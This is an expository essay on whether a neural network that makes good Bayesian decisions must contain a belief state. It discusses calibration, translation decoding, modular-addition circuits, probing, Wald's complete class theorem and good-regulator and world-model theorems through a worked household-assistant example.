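A network is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that events it gives a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time. Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, cite earlier evidence that many networks decide very well but are poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues, whom they cite, found that among classifiers of some popular designs, the more accurate ones tended to be worse calibrated.

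In the bat example, an assistant that states a probability of 0.12 when the true posterior is 0.3 still asks, because both numbers lie between 0.1 and 0.75. A similar error near a threshold would change the action. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions either. An assistant that gave every message a probability of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated if one message in five concerned an animal, but it would always ask, even if the speaker had just said the bat was flying around the kitchen.

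Huang and Yuan trained a transformer with 60 million parameters on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and compared several ways of choosing a translation.

| Output | BLEU | Log-probability (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Random sample | 5.4 | −62.2 |
| Most probable token at each step (greedy) | 25.6 | −6.3 |
| Beam search, 16 partial sentences | 27.1 | −5.6 |
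| Beam search, 1,024 partial sentences | 8.6 | −4.2 |
| Human translation | 42.5 | −18.4 |

A more thorough search found more probable but much worse sentences. Eikema and Aziz blame such failures largely on MAP decoding. Huang and Yuan reply that for tasks like translation, MAP decoding is provably optimal if the probabilities are accurate, so the probabilities must be inaccurate. The French example counts against that reply, because its probabilities are correct by assumption and the mode is still not the best output once the utility gives credit for a near-synonym.

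But the probabilities in this experiment look wrong. A log-probability of −4.3 means the network gave the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the training set would have contained about 225 empty translations, but it contained none. And if the network's distribution matched the choices of human translators, random samples from it would be about as good as human translations, but they scored 5.4 against 42.5. The low probability of each human translation isn't suspicious in itself, because a long sentence has a huge number of acceptable translations that share the total probability.

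Huang and Yuan propose that the network has learned preferences instead. To output probabilities, the network computes a raw score for each token, then uses a function called the softmax to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so greedy decoding works equally well whether the scores stand for probabilities or for utilities. To test this, they trained networks to maximise the gap between the score of the correct token and the average score of tokens drawn from the network's own distribution. Greedy decoding then performed about as well as after training on log loss, and often slightly better.

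They also derived a new formula for converting the scores into probabilities. Sampling from the new probabilities raised BLEU from 5.4 to 20.0. But they were zero for 2,614 of the 2,737 human translations in the test set, so they can't accurately describe what translators write. The experiment is better evidence that good greedy decisions don't require accurate probabilities than that the network has a second, correct set of them.

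A probability of words also differs from a belief about the world. Many different sentences can report the same event, so an experimenter who wants the probability of the event has to add up the probabilities of all of them. Even that sum reflects what people write, so a network could match its training text perfectly and still give a misleading answer. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

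Poor calibration doesn't rule out a belief state. If the assistant always states a probability of 0.12 when the posterior is 0.3, and every other posterior also has its own output, an experimenter could recover the posterior exactly with a conversion table. But if the assistant states 0.99 both when the posterior is 0.8 and when it is 0.95, no table can separate the two cases. The hidden layers may still distinguish them, even though the training loss didn't require it.

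## Why good actions do not prove that a belief state is inside

Suppose training has succeeded and the household assistant makes the MBR decision on every message it receives. Step 4 is the inference that its later layers compute this decision from a belief that the earlier layers supply. There are five main objections to this inference.

### Different computations can produce the same actions

In principle, a lookup table that lists the best action for each possible message could replace the assistant. Its behaviour would match the MBR decision exactly. The person who wrote the table may have calculated probabilities, but the table contains none, and looking up "Deal with the bat" doesn't involve weighing one meaning against another.

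The usual reply is that tables don't generalise. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, far too many for any table or training set. A network that acts well on new messages has to use regularities in the old ones. There is also evidence that training can replace memorised answers with something more general. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Nanda and colleagues, who divided a network's training on an arithmetic task into three phases. The network first memorised examples, then formed a circuit (a group of components that compute something together), and finally went through a "cleanup" phase.

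But an assistant that doesn't use a table could still choose good actions without having beliefs. It could find the most similar message in its training data and copy the best action for that message. This would generalise to some extent without calculating p.

Nanda's task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on the same task with 59 numbers instead of 12. They described two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers around a circle.

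The Clock algorithm adds angles. With 12 numbers, each step around the circle is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it is near the edge at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The network therefore only needs to find which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint belongs to.

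Networks of both kinds reached 100% accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues used the raw scores behind the answers to tell them apart. In the Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock algorithm, the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, because a midpoint close to the centre is harder to classify. When the researchers isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Networks that relied more on attention tended to behave more like the Clock algorithm.

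Two later papers dispute this interpretation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analyses each group of neurons as a whole and finds the same disc-shaped arrangement of inputs in both types of network, including two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The disc matches the Pizza, and the paper concludes that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

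Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this has to depend on the level of abstraction. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a difference that affects what a probe can decode. When a network received the vectors for the two numbers side by side, its first layer formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) where the others formed a disc. Both networks add correctly, but a probe could recover the order of the numbers only from the torus, because a position on the disc depends only on the sum of the two vectors.

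He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide clearer cases in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They constructed two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs after a fixed delay have exactly the same probabilities for every input. They also proved that establishing a claim about a mechanism with error rate α takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, where D is the average evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If an experimenter only sets the inputs and reads the outputs at that delay, D is zero for these two systems, so no number of trials is enough to tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

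Trained networks also varied internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) reports a starker contrast between networks that all output the same picture of a skull. Those from an open-ended evolutionary search had well-organised internal representations, while those from ordinary training had disorganised ones.

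Good actions on new messages make a literal lookup table very unlikely, but they don't show whether the network uses beliefs or generalises in some other way.

### One loss table needs only part of the posterior

Asking is the best action when p is between the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.75. The prefix can therefore merge a message with p = 0.3 and one with p = 0.7, even though their likelier meanings differ. A prefix that passes on only which of the three actions is best transmits at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per message.

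The best reply is that evidence often arrives in pieces. Suppose the speaker adds a second sentence that doubles the odds of an animal. The probability rises from 0.3 to 0.46 in one conversation and from 0.7 to 0.82 in the other. The assistant should still ask in the first but should now call wildlife control in the second. A recurrent network that was in the same state after the first sentence of both conversations couldn't do both. To act well, it needs different states for any two histories that would call for different actions after the same possible next sentence, and this brings it closer to storing p.

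The reply is weaker for transformers, because their later attention steps can use the earlier words again. It also doesn't apply at the end of the conversation, when no more evidence can arrive and merging the cases is harmless.

A network also does not have to merge them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums. Rotating or stretching the hidden layer's activations in such a network leaves every output the same if the output layer reverses the change. The paper derives formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training loss. Some of these solutions carry irrelevant details of the input into the hidden layer and cancel them in the output layer. Minimizing the loss constrains the hidden layer so little that the researchers could choose optimal weights for which a plot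 of its activations formed the shape of an elephant.

The solutions with the smallest weights drop the irrelevant details. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights requires representations that reflect the network's task, while robustness to noise in the input and low error on new data do not. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave the same result.

This complicates the four-step argument. A probe might recover p from the assistant's activations only because the assistant hasn't discarded irrelevant information. If the result carries over from linear networks, training that makes the weights more robust could favour the three action labels over p, since this task doesn't require distinguishing 0.3 from 0.7.

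The objection is therefore correct for a single decision under a single loss. The argument shows only that the activations contain enough information to make that decision well. Merging belief states that call for the same action would worsen the network's decisions only if it faced further demands, such as having to decide well under many different losses.

### The belief need not be explicit at any layer

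Step 4 applies to any cut, including one before the first layer, where h(x) is just the message x. The message trivially counts as a belief state, even in an untrained network. After the last layer, only the word "ask" remains.

Between these two points, a network can't regain information about its input once it has lost it. The posterior therefore remains recoverable up to some depth and may then disappear. But no layer has to represent it explicitly, because the network could keep the words of the message almost intact and convert them into an action in the last few layers.

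One can make the claim informative by requiring that a simple probe recover p. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn from its own training that one in five messages about bats concerns an animal, learn how people use "deal with", and apply Bayes' rule to the words. The probe itself would then have computed the belief. Researchers often avoid this by limiting the probe to a weighted sum of the activations.

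Even a weighted sum can be too generous. For "Deal with the bat", the logarithm of the odds of an animal is

ln(0.2/0.8) + ln(0.6/0.35) = −1.39 + 0.54 = −0.85

which corresponds to p = 0.3. If every phrase contributes independent evidence like this, the log-odds are a weighted sum over the phrases in the message. A probe on the raw message would then succeed as well. An experimenter therefore needs to compare the probe's accuracy on h(x) with the accuracy of an equally simple probe on x.

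Another possible requirement is compression, meaning that messages with the same posterior have the same or very similar activations. A network that copies its input fails this test. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) deliberately trains for compression. It gives a network the beginning and end of a text and trains it to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. The network succeeds on problems that ordinary forward-only transformers struggle with, which the paper attributes to a compact belief state. But compression alone isn't enough, because the three action labels are more compressed than p.

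Third, the suffix must be shallow. Given p, the expected losses in the bat example are 10p, 4(1 − p) and 1, so one layer of weighted sums and a comparison are enough to choose the action. If the suffix can do no more than that, the prefix must have done most of the inference. But the prefix might still output three otherwise arbitrary scores that rank the right action first.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a stronger result for the final layer. If two models behave equivalently and meet certain technical conditions, an invertible linear map plus a shift converts the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. Anything a weighted-sum probe can read from one model's final layer, a retrained probe can therefore read from the other's. The result doesn't show that either model encodes a posterior, and the middle layers can still differ.

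Sometimes no single cut through the network is right for every input. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of objects as a series of moves rearranged them. They found no evidence that the models update the order after each move, as a pipeline would, and as the robot in the corridor does with its belief. One of the two mechanisms they found combines neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. In its ideal form, this mechanism makes the order after eight moves available after three layers, while the order after 64 moves takes six.

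A probe after the third layer would then find the current order only in short sequences. In longer ones, it would find the combined effect of the last eight moves, which is useful for computing the state but isn't the state. The order was always certain in these experiments, so they don't test whether the models represent probabilities.

A search through many layers and many possible encodings may find a match by accident. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a small network trained on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by looking for parts of the network that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

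This objection shows that the claim "the activations contain a belief state" is trivially true at the input and unproven elsewhere. If the claim also required a simple decoder, compression and a shallow suffix, an experiment on a particular network could refute it, but good actions don't imply any of these three properties.

### Almost any sensible policy is Bayesian for some prior and loss

A decision rule, or policy, assigns an action to every input, perhaps with some randomness. Its risk in a state w is its average loss when the world is in that state. A rule is admissible if no other rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that admissible rules and Bayesian rules are nearly the same.

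With finitely many states, his complete class theorem applies if rules may randomise and the set of achievable risks is bounded below and includes its lower boundary. Every admissible rule then minimises expected loss for some prior. If a rule doesn't minimise expected loss for any prior, some Bayes rule is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The condition on the risks always holds when there are finitely many inputs and actions and the losses are finite. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes rules.

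A graph shows the reason when there are two states. Each rule is a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. Randomising between two rules gives every point on the line between them, so the achievable risks form a convex shape. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch it without cutting through. The slope of that line gives the prior for which the rule is best.

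So being Bayesian in this sense requires very little. An assistant that ignored every message and stored every bat would be making MBR decisions under a prior that gives animals zero probability, and it would need no internal representation of anything.

Even a policy that responds sensibly to evidence doesn't reveal the beliefs behind it. The expected loss of an action depends on the prior multiplied by the loss, so one can increase the prior probability of a state and reduce all the losses in that state to compensate. These two assistants have different priors and losses, but they choose the same action for every possible message:

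| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of an animal | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss for storing an animal | 10 | 4 |
| Loss for calling wildlife control about a baseball bat | 4 | 6.4 |
| Loss for asking, if an animal | 1 | 0.4 |
| Loss for asking, if a baseball bat | 1 | 1.6 |
| Posterior after "Deal with the bat" | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Expected loss of storing, calling, asking | 3, 2.8, 1 | 2.53, 2.36, 0.84 |

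Assistant A considers a baseball bat more likely and Assistant B considers an animal more likely, yet both ask. For this message, each of B's expected losses is A's divided by about 1.19, so both assistants rank the actions in the same order. The same is true for every other message, though the divisor differs.

A probe wouldn't determine which probability a network encodes either. B's odds of an animal are always four times A's, so their log-odds differ by a constant. A probe that can add a constant would therefore recover A's posterior from B's activations as easily as from A's own. Both networks have a belief state in the wide sense, but to decide whether the encoded probability is 0.3 or 0.63, we need to know more about how the network uses it.

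Being able to describe a network in Bayesian terms doesn't make any one set of probabilities the network's own. Bertsch and colleagues showed that several methods of generating text can be rewritten as special cases of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, although their inventors didn't describe them that way. Huang and Yuan replaced the softmax with their own formula for a translation network's probabilities, and picking the most probable output then scored 17.3 BLEU points higher.

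Wald's theorem is a serious problem only for someone who observes a policy first and then looks for a prior and a loss to fit it. Experimenters can instead fix both in advance. If messages about animals make up one-fifth of the data and the loss table is the one used in training, each message has one correct posterior and usually one best action. A network can fail to take that action, so passing the test is informative about its behaviour.

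### Nobody tests every input

Step 2 of the argument assumes good actions on every input, but training and testing cover only a finite sample. If an assistant makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen messages, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3% on messages from the same source. The test doesn't support that bound for messages from other sources. Average loss can also be low despite rare disasters, since storing a live animal once in 1,000 messages adds only 0.01 to the average.

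A network with a fixed number of layers may also be unable to make perfect MBR decisions on every input, because it does a limited amount of computation before it acts. The exact posterior over 40 connected yes-or-no facts can require a sum over more than a trillion combinations, and no known efficient method avoids such sums in every case. On difficult inputs, the network must approximate or guess.

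Step 2 of the argument requires only that the network approximate MBR decisions, but a collection of shortcuts can also approximate them well on the training data. Suppose every training message that mentions the attic concerns an animal, and every one that mentions the garage concerns a baseball bat. An assistant could call wildlife control when a message mentions "attic", store the bat when it mentions "garage", and otherwise ask. It would do well on the training messages, but it would wrongly call wildlife control if someone told it that the cricket bat was in the attic.

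Li and colleagues found that one of the two mechanisms their models used includes a shortcut. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on the number of swaps it takes, and working out which is much easier than finding the full order. With five objects, knowing whether the rearrangement is even or odd eliminates 60 of the 120 possible orders. Models that used this shortcut had to find the right order among the remaining 60 by other means, and some did so in a brittle way that performed worse on long sequences. Whether a model learned the shortcut varied randomly between training runs, though the researchers could encourage or discourage it with an intermediate training task.

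Several flawed procedures can even combine to perform perfectly. The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the answer. Zhong and colleagues' networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that opposite numbers on one circle weren't opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4% and six gave 100%. Modular addition with 59 numbers has only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all. They can't check every English sentence, and a system may give good directions on most routes even if its implied map of the city is incoherent.

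The best answer to this objection involves looking inside the network. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B that handles both ordinary addition and questions such as which month is six months after August. The paper argues that finding such a general circuit gives us a reason to trust the model on additions nobody has tested, as long as the circuit still controls the output. Similarly, finding a general mechanism for computing and using beliefs would give us a reason to expect good decisions on new messages. But the four-step argument goes in the opposite direction and tries to infer the mechanism from good decisions on every message.

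## What changes when one representation must serve many tasks

With one fixed loss table, the household assistant can treat p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 alike, because it should ask in both cases. It can no longer do this if the losses vary and it learns them only after processing the message, because it must then prepare for every loss table it might receive. This requirement repairs much of the four-step argument.

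### The bat example with a varying cost of asking

Suppose the loss from asking a question is c instead of always 1, because the speaker is sometimes free to talk and sometimes in a meeting. The assistant reads "Deal with the bat", and its prefix produces h(x) before the assistant receives c. The expected losses of storing, calling wildlife control and asking are 10p, 4(1 − p) and c, so asking is best when p is between c/10 and 1 − c/4.

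| Cost of asking | Store the bat | Ask | Call wildlife control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 |
| 2 | p below 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.5 | p above 0.5 |
| 2.5 | p below 0.25 | p from 0.25 to 0.375 | p above 0.375 |
| 3 | p below 0.29 | Never | p above 0.29 |

The two thresholds meet at p of about 0.29, when c is about 2.86. Above that cost, asking is never worthwhile.

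At c = 2, the assistant should still ask when p = 0.3, but it should call wildlife control when p = 0.7. If a prefix merged these two messages, the assistant would make a mistake on one of them.

For any two different probabilities, p₁ < p₂, some value of c makes the best action at p₁ differ from the best action at p₂. If both are at most 2/7 (about 0.29), any c between 10p₁ and 10p₂ makes storing the bat best at p₁ and asking best at p₂. If both are at least 2/7, any c between 4(1 − p₂) and 4(1 − p₁) makes asking best at p₁ and calling wildlife control best at p₂. For example, with c = 2.78, the assistant should ask at 0.3 but call at 0.31. If the probabilities are on opposite sides of 2/7, c = 3 makes storing best at p₁ and calling best at p₂.

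### The general theorem

Let q be a query that fixes the loss, so that L_q(a, w) is the loss of action a in state w under that query. The prefix forms h(x) before q arrives, and the suffix then outputs g(h(x), q). The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. For every input x and every query q, g(h(x), q) is an MBR action under L_q.
2. For any two different posteriors that the inputs can produce, there is a query under which each posterior has a single best action and the two actions differ.

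It follows that h(x) is posterior-sufficient. To prove this, suppose h(x) = h(x′) for two inputs with different posteriors. By the second assumption, some query q has a single best action a for x and a different one, a′, for x′. By the first assumption, g(h(x), q) = a and g(h(x′), q) = a′. But g receives the same activations and query both times, so it can't give two different outputs. Inputs with equal activations must therefore have equal posteriors, so the posterior is a function of the activations.

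The second assumption requires the best actions to be unique because the proof would fail if there were a tie. For example, at p = 0.3 and c = 2.8, asking and calling are equally good, so the suffix could call at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 without making a mistake. Ties under other queries don't affect the proof.

When there are more than two states, each query can offer a bet that costs t and pays 1 if state w is true. The best response is to take the bet if p(w|x) is above t and decline it if p(w|x) is below t. Two different posteriors must assign different probabilities to some state, and if a bet on that state is priced between those probabilities, taking it is best under one posterior and declining it is best under the other. A network that responds optimally to bets on every state at every price must therefore retain the whole posterior. But if no query depends on the species of the bat,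 the network can discard any information about the species.

The theorem determines which messages the network must distinguish, but not how it represents the distinction. At p = 0.3, the prefix could encode the plan "ask if it costs less than 2.8, otherwise call wildlife control". Each value of p gives a different plan, so an experimenter could use a table to convert plans into probabilities. The activations would then count as a belief state in the wide sense, even though the network might never multiply a probability by a loss.

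### What the proof leaves open

A prefix that copies the message satisfies the theorem, since the posterior is a function of the message. Having to answer many queries prevents the network from discarding too much information, but doesn't force it to discard any. The theorem therefore answers the objection that a network could merge beliefs, but not the objection that no layer has to represent a belief explicitly.

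The proof also requires perfect decisions, while training produces approximate ones. Suppose messages with p = 0.3 and p = 0.35 are equally common, and c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3. Merging the two messages matters only when c is between 2.6 and 2.8, and it raises the average loss by less than 0.002. Merging 0.3 with 0.7 raises it by about 0.11, because the wider gap affects more queries and makes the mistakes worse. A network with a nearly minimal average loss must therefore separate common messages whose posteriors differ greatly, but it may merge those whose posteriors differ only slightly.

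Limiting the queries has a similar effect. If c only takes the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the thresholds divide the possible values of p into 12 ranges. The assistant can then represent p = 0.3 and p = 0.35 the same way and still make perfect decisions.

Transformers raise a different problem, because no single vector is a bottleneck. In a recurrent network, the state vector is all that remains of the message when the query arrives. In a transformer that processes text from left to right, the embeddings of the message don't depend on a query that comes after it, but the query's tokens can attend to those embeddings at every layer. Those in the earliest layers encode the message almost word for word, so the embeddings from all layers together are posterior-sufficient whatever the network has learned.

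The order of the inputs also matters. If the assistant learns that c = 2 before it reads the message, it can work out the action immediately and keep only the label in its prefix representation.

### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The idea that successful control requires a model is older than deep learning. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove it for any "regulator", from an airport's control tower to the brain. They hoped the proof would provide the basis for a theoretical neurology.

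They count a regulator as successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which means making them as predictable as possible. Suppose that in some state of the system, an optimal regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting probability from one action to the other to make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, so it wasn't optimal. Any randomness in an optimal regulator therefore makes no difference to the outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator has none. Its action is a function of the system's state.

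Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. By this definition, an assistant that can see the bat is a model of it if the assistant stores every baseball bat and calls wildlife control about every animal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that always does the same thing also qualifies. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem provides no evidence that an agent needs one. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the true state, so the regulator has no uncertainty about it. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex.

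In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem describes how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation. As with Wald's theorem, the fact that an agent can be interpreted this way doesn't establish what is inside it.

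Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the result in two stages. The first changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility and gives the regulator only evidence about the state. The simplest optimal regulator then chooses the same action for any two inputs with the same posterior, so it behaves as if it calculated the posterior and used nothing else. Wentworth stresses that only the behaviour is equivalent, and the regulator may never calculate a posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows the outcome to be partly random.

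In the second stage, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator stores something about the first round in a memory, then receives the second round, which determines the "game" it must play. The memory must allow optimal play in every game while holding as little information as possible. Wentworth proves that such a memory is equivalent to the posterior. The memory must distinguish inputs with different posteriors because some game requires different play for them, just as in the many-query theorem. If two inputs have the same posterior, each game requires the same play for both, so distinguishing them would store unnecessary information.

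The second half of this proof rules out copying. If "Deal with the bat" and some other message both give p = 0.3, the memory must be the same after both. But this depends entirely on requiring the memory to hold as little information as possible. Braun and colleagues showed with linear networks that training to reduce loss doesn't impose this requirement. A recurrent network with a small state vector has less room for irrelevant details, though it may still have more room than it needs.

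### Changing environments and long sequences of goals

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment instead of the loss. Moving the assistant to a house with a bat roost is one such change, or "distributional shift". The paper considers agents with limited regret under a large set of shifts, meaning that they perform close to the best possible under each one. Such an agent's policies are enough to recover an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data, or an exact one if the agent is optimal.

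The bat example shows how a policy can reveal part of that process. Suppose an experimenter tells an optimal assistant what share of messages about bats concern animals, then sends it "Deal with the bat", where asking again incurs a loss of 1. As that share rises, the assistant switches from storing to asking when its posterior probability of an animal passes 0.1, which happens at a share of about 6.1%. The experimenter can calculate from this switching point that the words "deal with" multiply the odds of an animal by about 1.7. A causal model would also describe what happens when someone intervenes, for example by moving the bat.

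Richens, Abel and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth. They prove that if an agent is good enough at deep goals, one can use its choices to recover the environment's transition probabilities (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action).

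The method uses either-or goals. Suppose the robot in the corridor can now see which square it is in, and an experimenter wants to know how often it succeeds in moving east from the second square. The robot can achieve its goal in two ways. It can start by moving west and then succeed at most k times in ten tries, or start by moving east and then succeed more than k times in ten. Its first move shows which option it has chosen.

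The true probability of success is 0.9, so in ten tries the robot succeeds at most eight times with probability 0.26 and at most nine times with probability 0.65. An optimal robot therefore switches to the first option when k reaches 9, from which the experimenter can infer that the probability is between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 tries, the robot switches at k = 90, which narrows the range to 0.894 to 0.904.

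In general, if P is the true probability and n is the depth of the goals, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ is the agent's failure rate, defined so that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. One hundred tries require a depth of 201. For the robot, the bound is then 0.03 if its choices are optimal, and still only 0.042 if δ = 0.5.

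Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals up to 600 steps deep, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment tests whether researchers can extract a model from behaviour. It does not test whether an end-to-end network acquires one.

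The result fails for short horizons. If every goal concerns only the next state, the agent just needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it. To reach the third square from the second in one step, the robot should move east whether its chance of success is 0.9 or 0.51. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent with such goals place no bound on any transition probability. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

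Single decisions were enough to reveal p in the bat example because the assistant weighs p against a known quantity, the penalty for asking, and varying that penalty locates p exactly. One-step goals, by contrast, only compare one unknown probability with another. In the longer goals, the number of successes out of ten or 100 tries serves the same purpose as the penalty. Which tasks are in the set therefore matters more than how many there are or how long each one is.

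A transition model is also different from a belief state. The agent in this theorem always sees the current state, so it has no uncertainty about it. The transition model describes how the environment changes, which is the same for every input, while a posterior must be computed separately for each input. The agent also knows its goal from the start, so its activations on any one occasion need only support one choice. The experimenter builds the transition model from the agent's choices under many goals.

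Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the world model, for example to plan. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in one environment. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y. An agent that knows the joint probabilities of their next values can plan for any goal, but those probabilities usually don't reveal which variable influences the other.

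### Hidden states and imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent can't observe the whole state, which matters most for beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to this case and to agents that randomise. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent could meet a weaker standard by flipping a coin to choose between the two options, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

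The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". To do as well as possible on the test goals, the agent only has to choose the more probable option at the start, and it can then move at random. It may also achieve a goal without being able to tell, because the goals refer to hidden states. If they referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need the transition probabilities. So the theorem still concerns how the environment works, and an agent can satisfy it without tracking which state it is in.

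Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals more directly with what an agent must remember. The agent bets on tests, each of which specifies some actions and asks whether a certain kind of observation will follow. If the probability of a positive result is m above or below one half, and the agent bets on the wrong side with probability v, then it misses out on a fraction

v × 4m / (1 + 2m)

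of the best possible chance of winning. Nayebi calls this fraction the normalised regret.

If a test has a probability of 0.7 after one history and 0.3 after another, equally common history, an agent that is in the same internal state after both must bet the same way, so it will be wrong half the time on average. With m = 0.2, its average regret is about 0.29. An agent with a lower average regret on this test can't have merged the two histories. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, merging them would produce a regret of only 0.02.

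Nayebi uses this approach to derive bounds on how far a capable agent's memory can merge different histories. The bounds require good performance on average rather than on every task, so they suit trained networks better than a theorem about perfect decisions does. Nayebi also emphasises that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

| Result | What the agent must do well | What this guarantees |
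|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Make outcomes predictable, in the simplest way | Its actions are a function of the system's state |
| Wentworth | Play every later game optimally with minimal memory | Its memory is equivalent to the posterior |
| Richens and Everitt | Act well under many changes to the environment | Its policies reveal an approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve deep goals when it can see the state | Its policy reveals the transition probabilities |
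| Cifuentes | Achieve deep goals about states it may not see | Its policy reveals the transition probabilities, less precisely |
| Nayebi | Bet well on average about future observations | Its memory separates histories with clearly different futures |

### Next-word prediction as a special case

Nayebi calls two histories distinguishable if some test has a different probability after one than after the other. If no test distinguishes them, they are equivalent for prediction, even if they imply different probabilities for some hidden fact. For a network that only predicts text, the tests are possible continuations.

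Next-word prediction fits the many-query theorem because later words act as queries. A recurrent network reads a text x, forms the state h(x), reads a continuation, and then outputs probabilities for the next word. Under log loss, only the true probabilities are optimal, so ties can't occur. If the network always predicts perfectly, then h(x) = h(x′) implies that every possible future has the same probability after x as after x′.

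A network that has to predict more than one word may have to distinguish texts that give the same probabilities for the next word. Suppose one text describes a fair coin, while another describes a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability that the first toss lands heads is 0.5 in both cases. If the first toss does land heads, the probability of heads on the second is still 0.5 for the fair coin, but 1 for the other. A recurrent network that represented both texts with the same state could give the right probability for the first toss, but it couldn't give the right probability for the second toss in both cases.

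Other differences never affect the predictions. If the outcomes of the tosses are all that the network ever has to predict, it can ignore whether the coin is copper or silver. In general, the probability of a future is

p(future|x) = Σ_w p(w|x) p(future|w)

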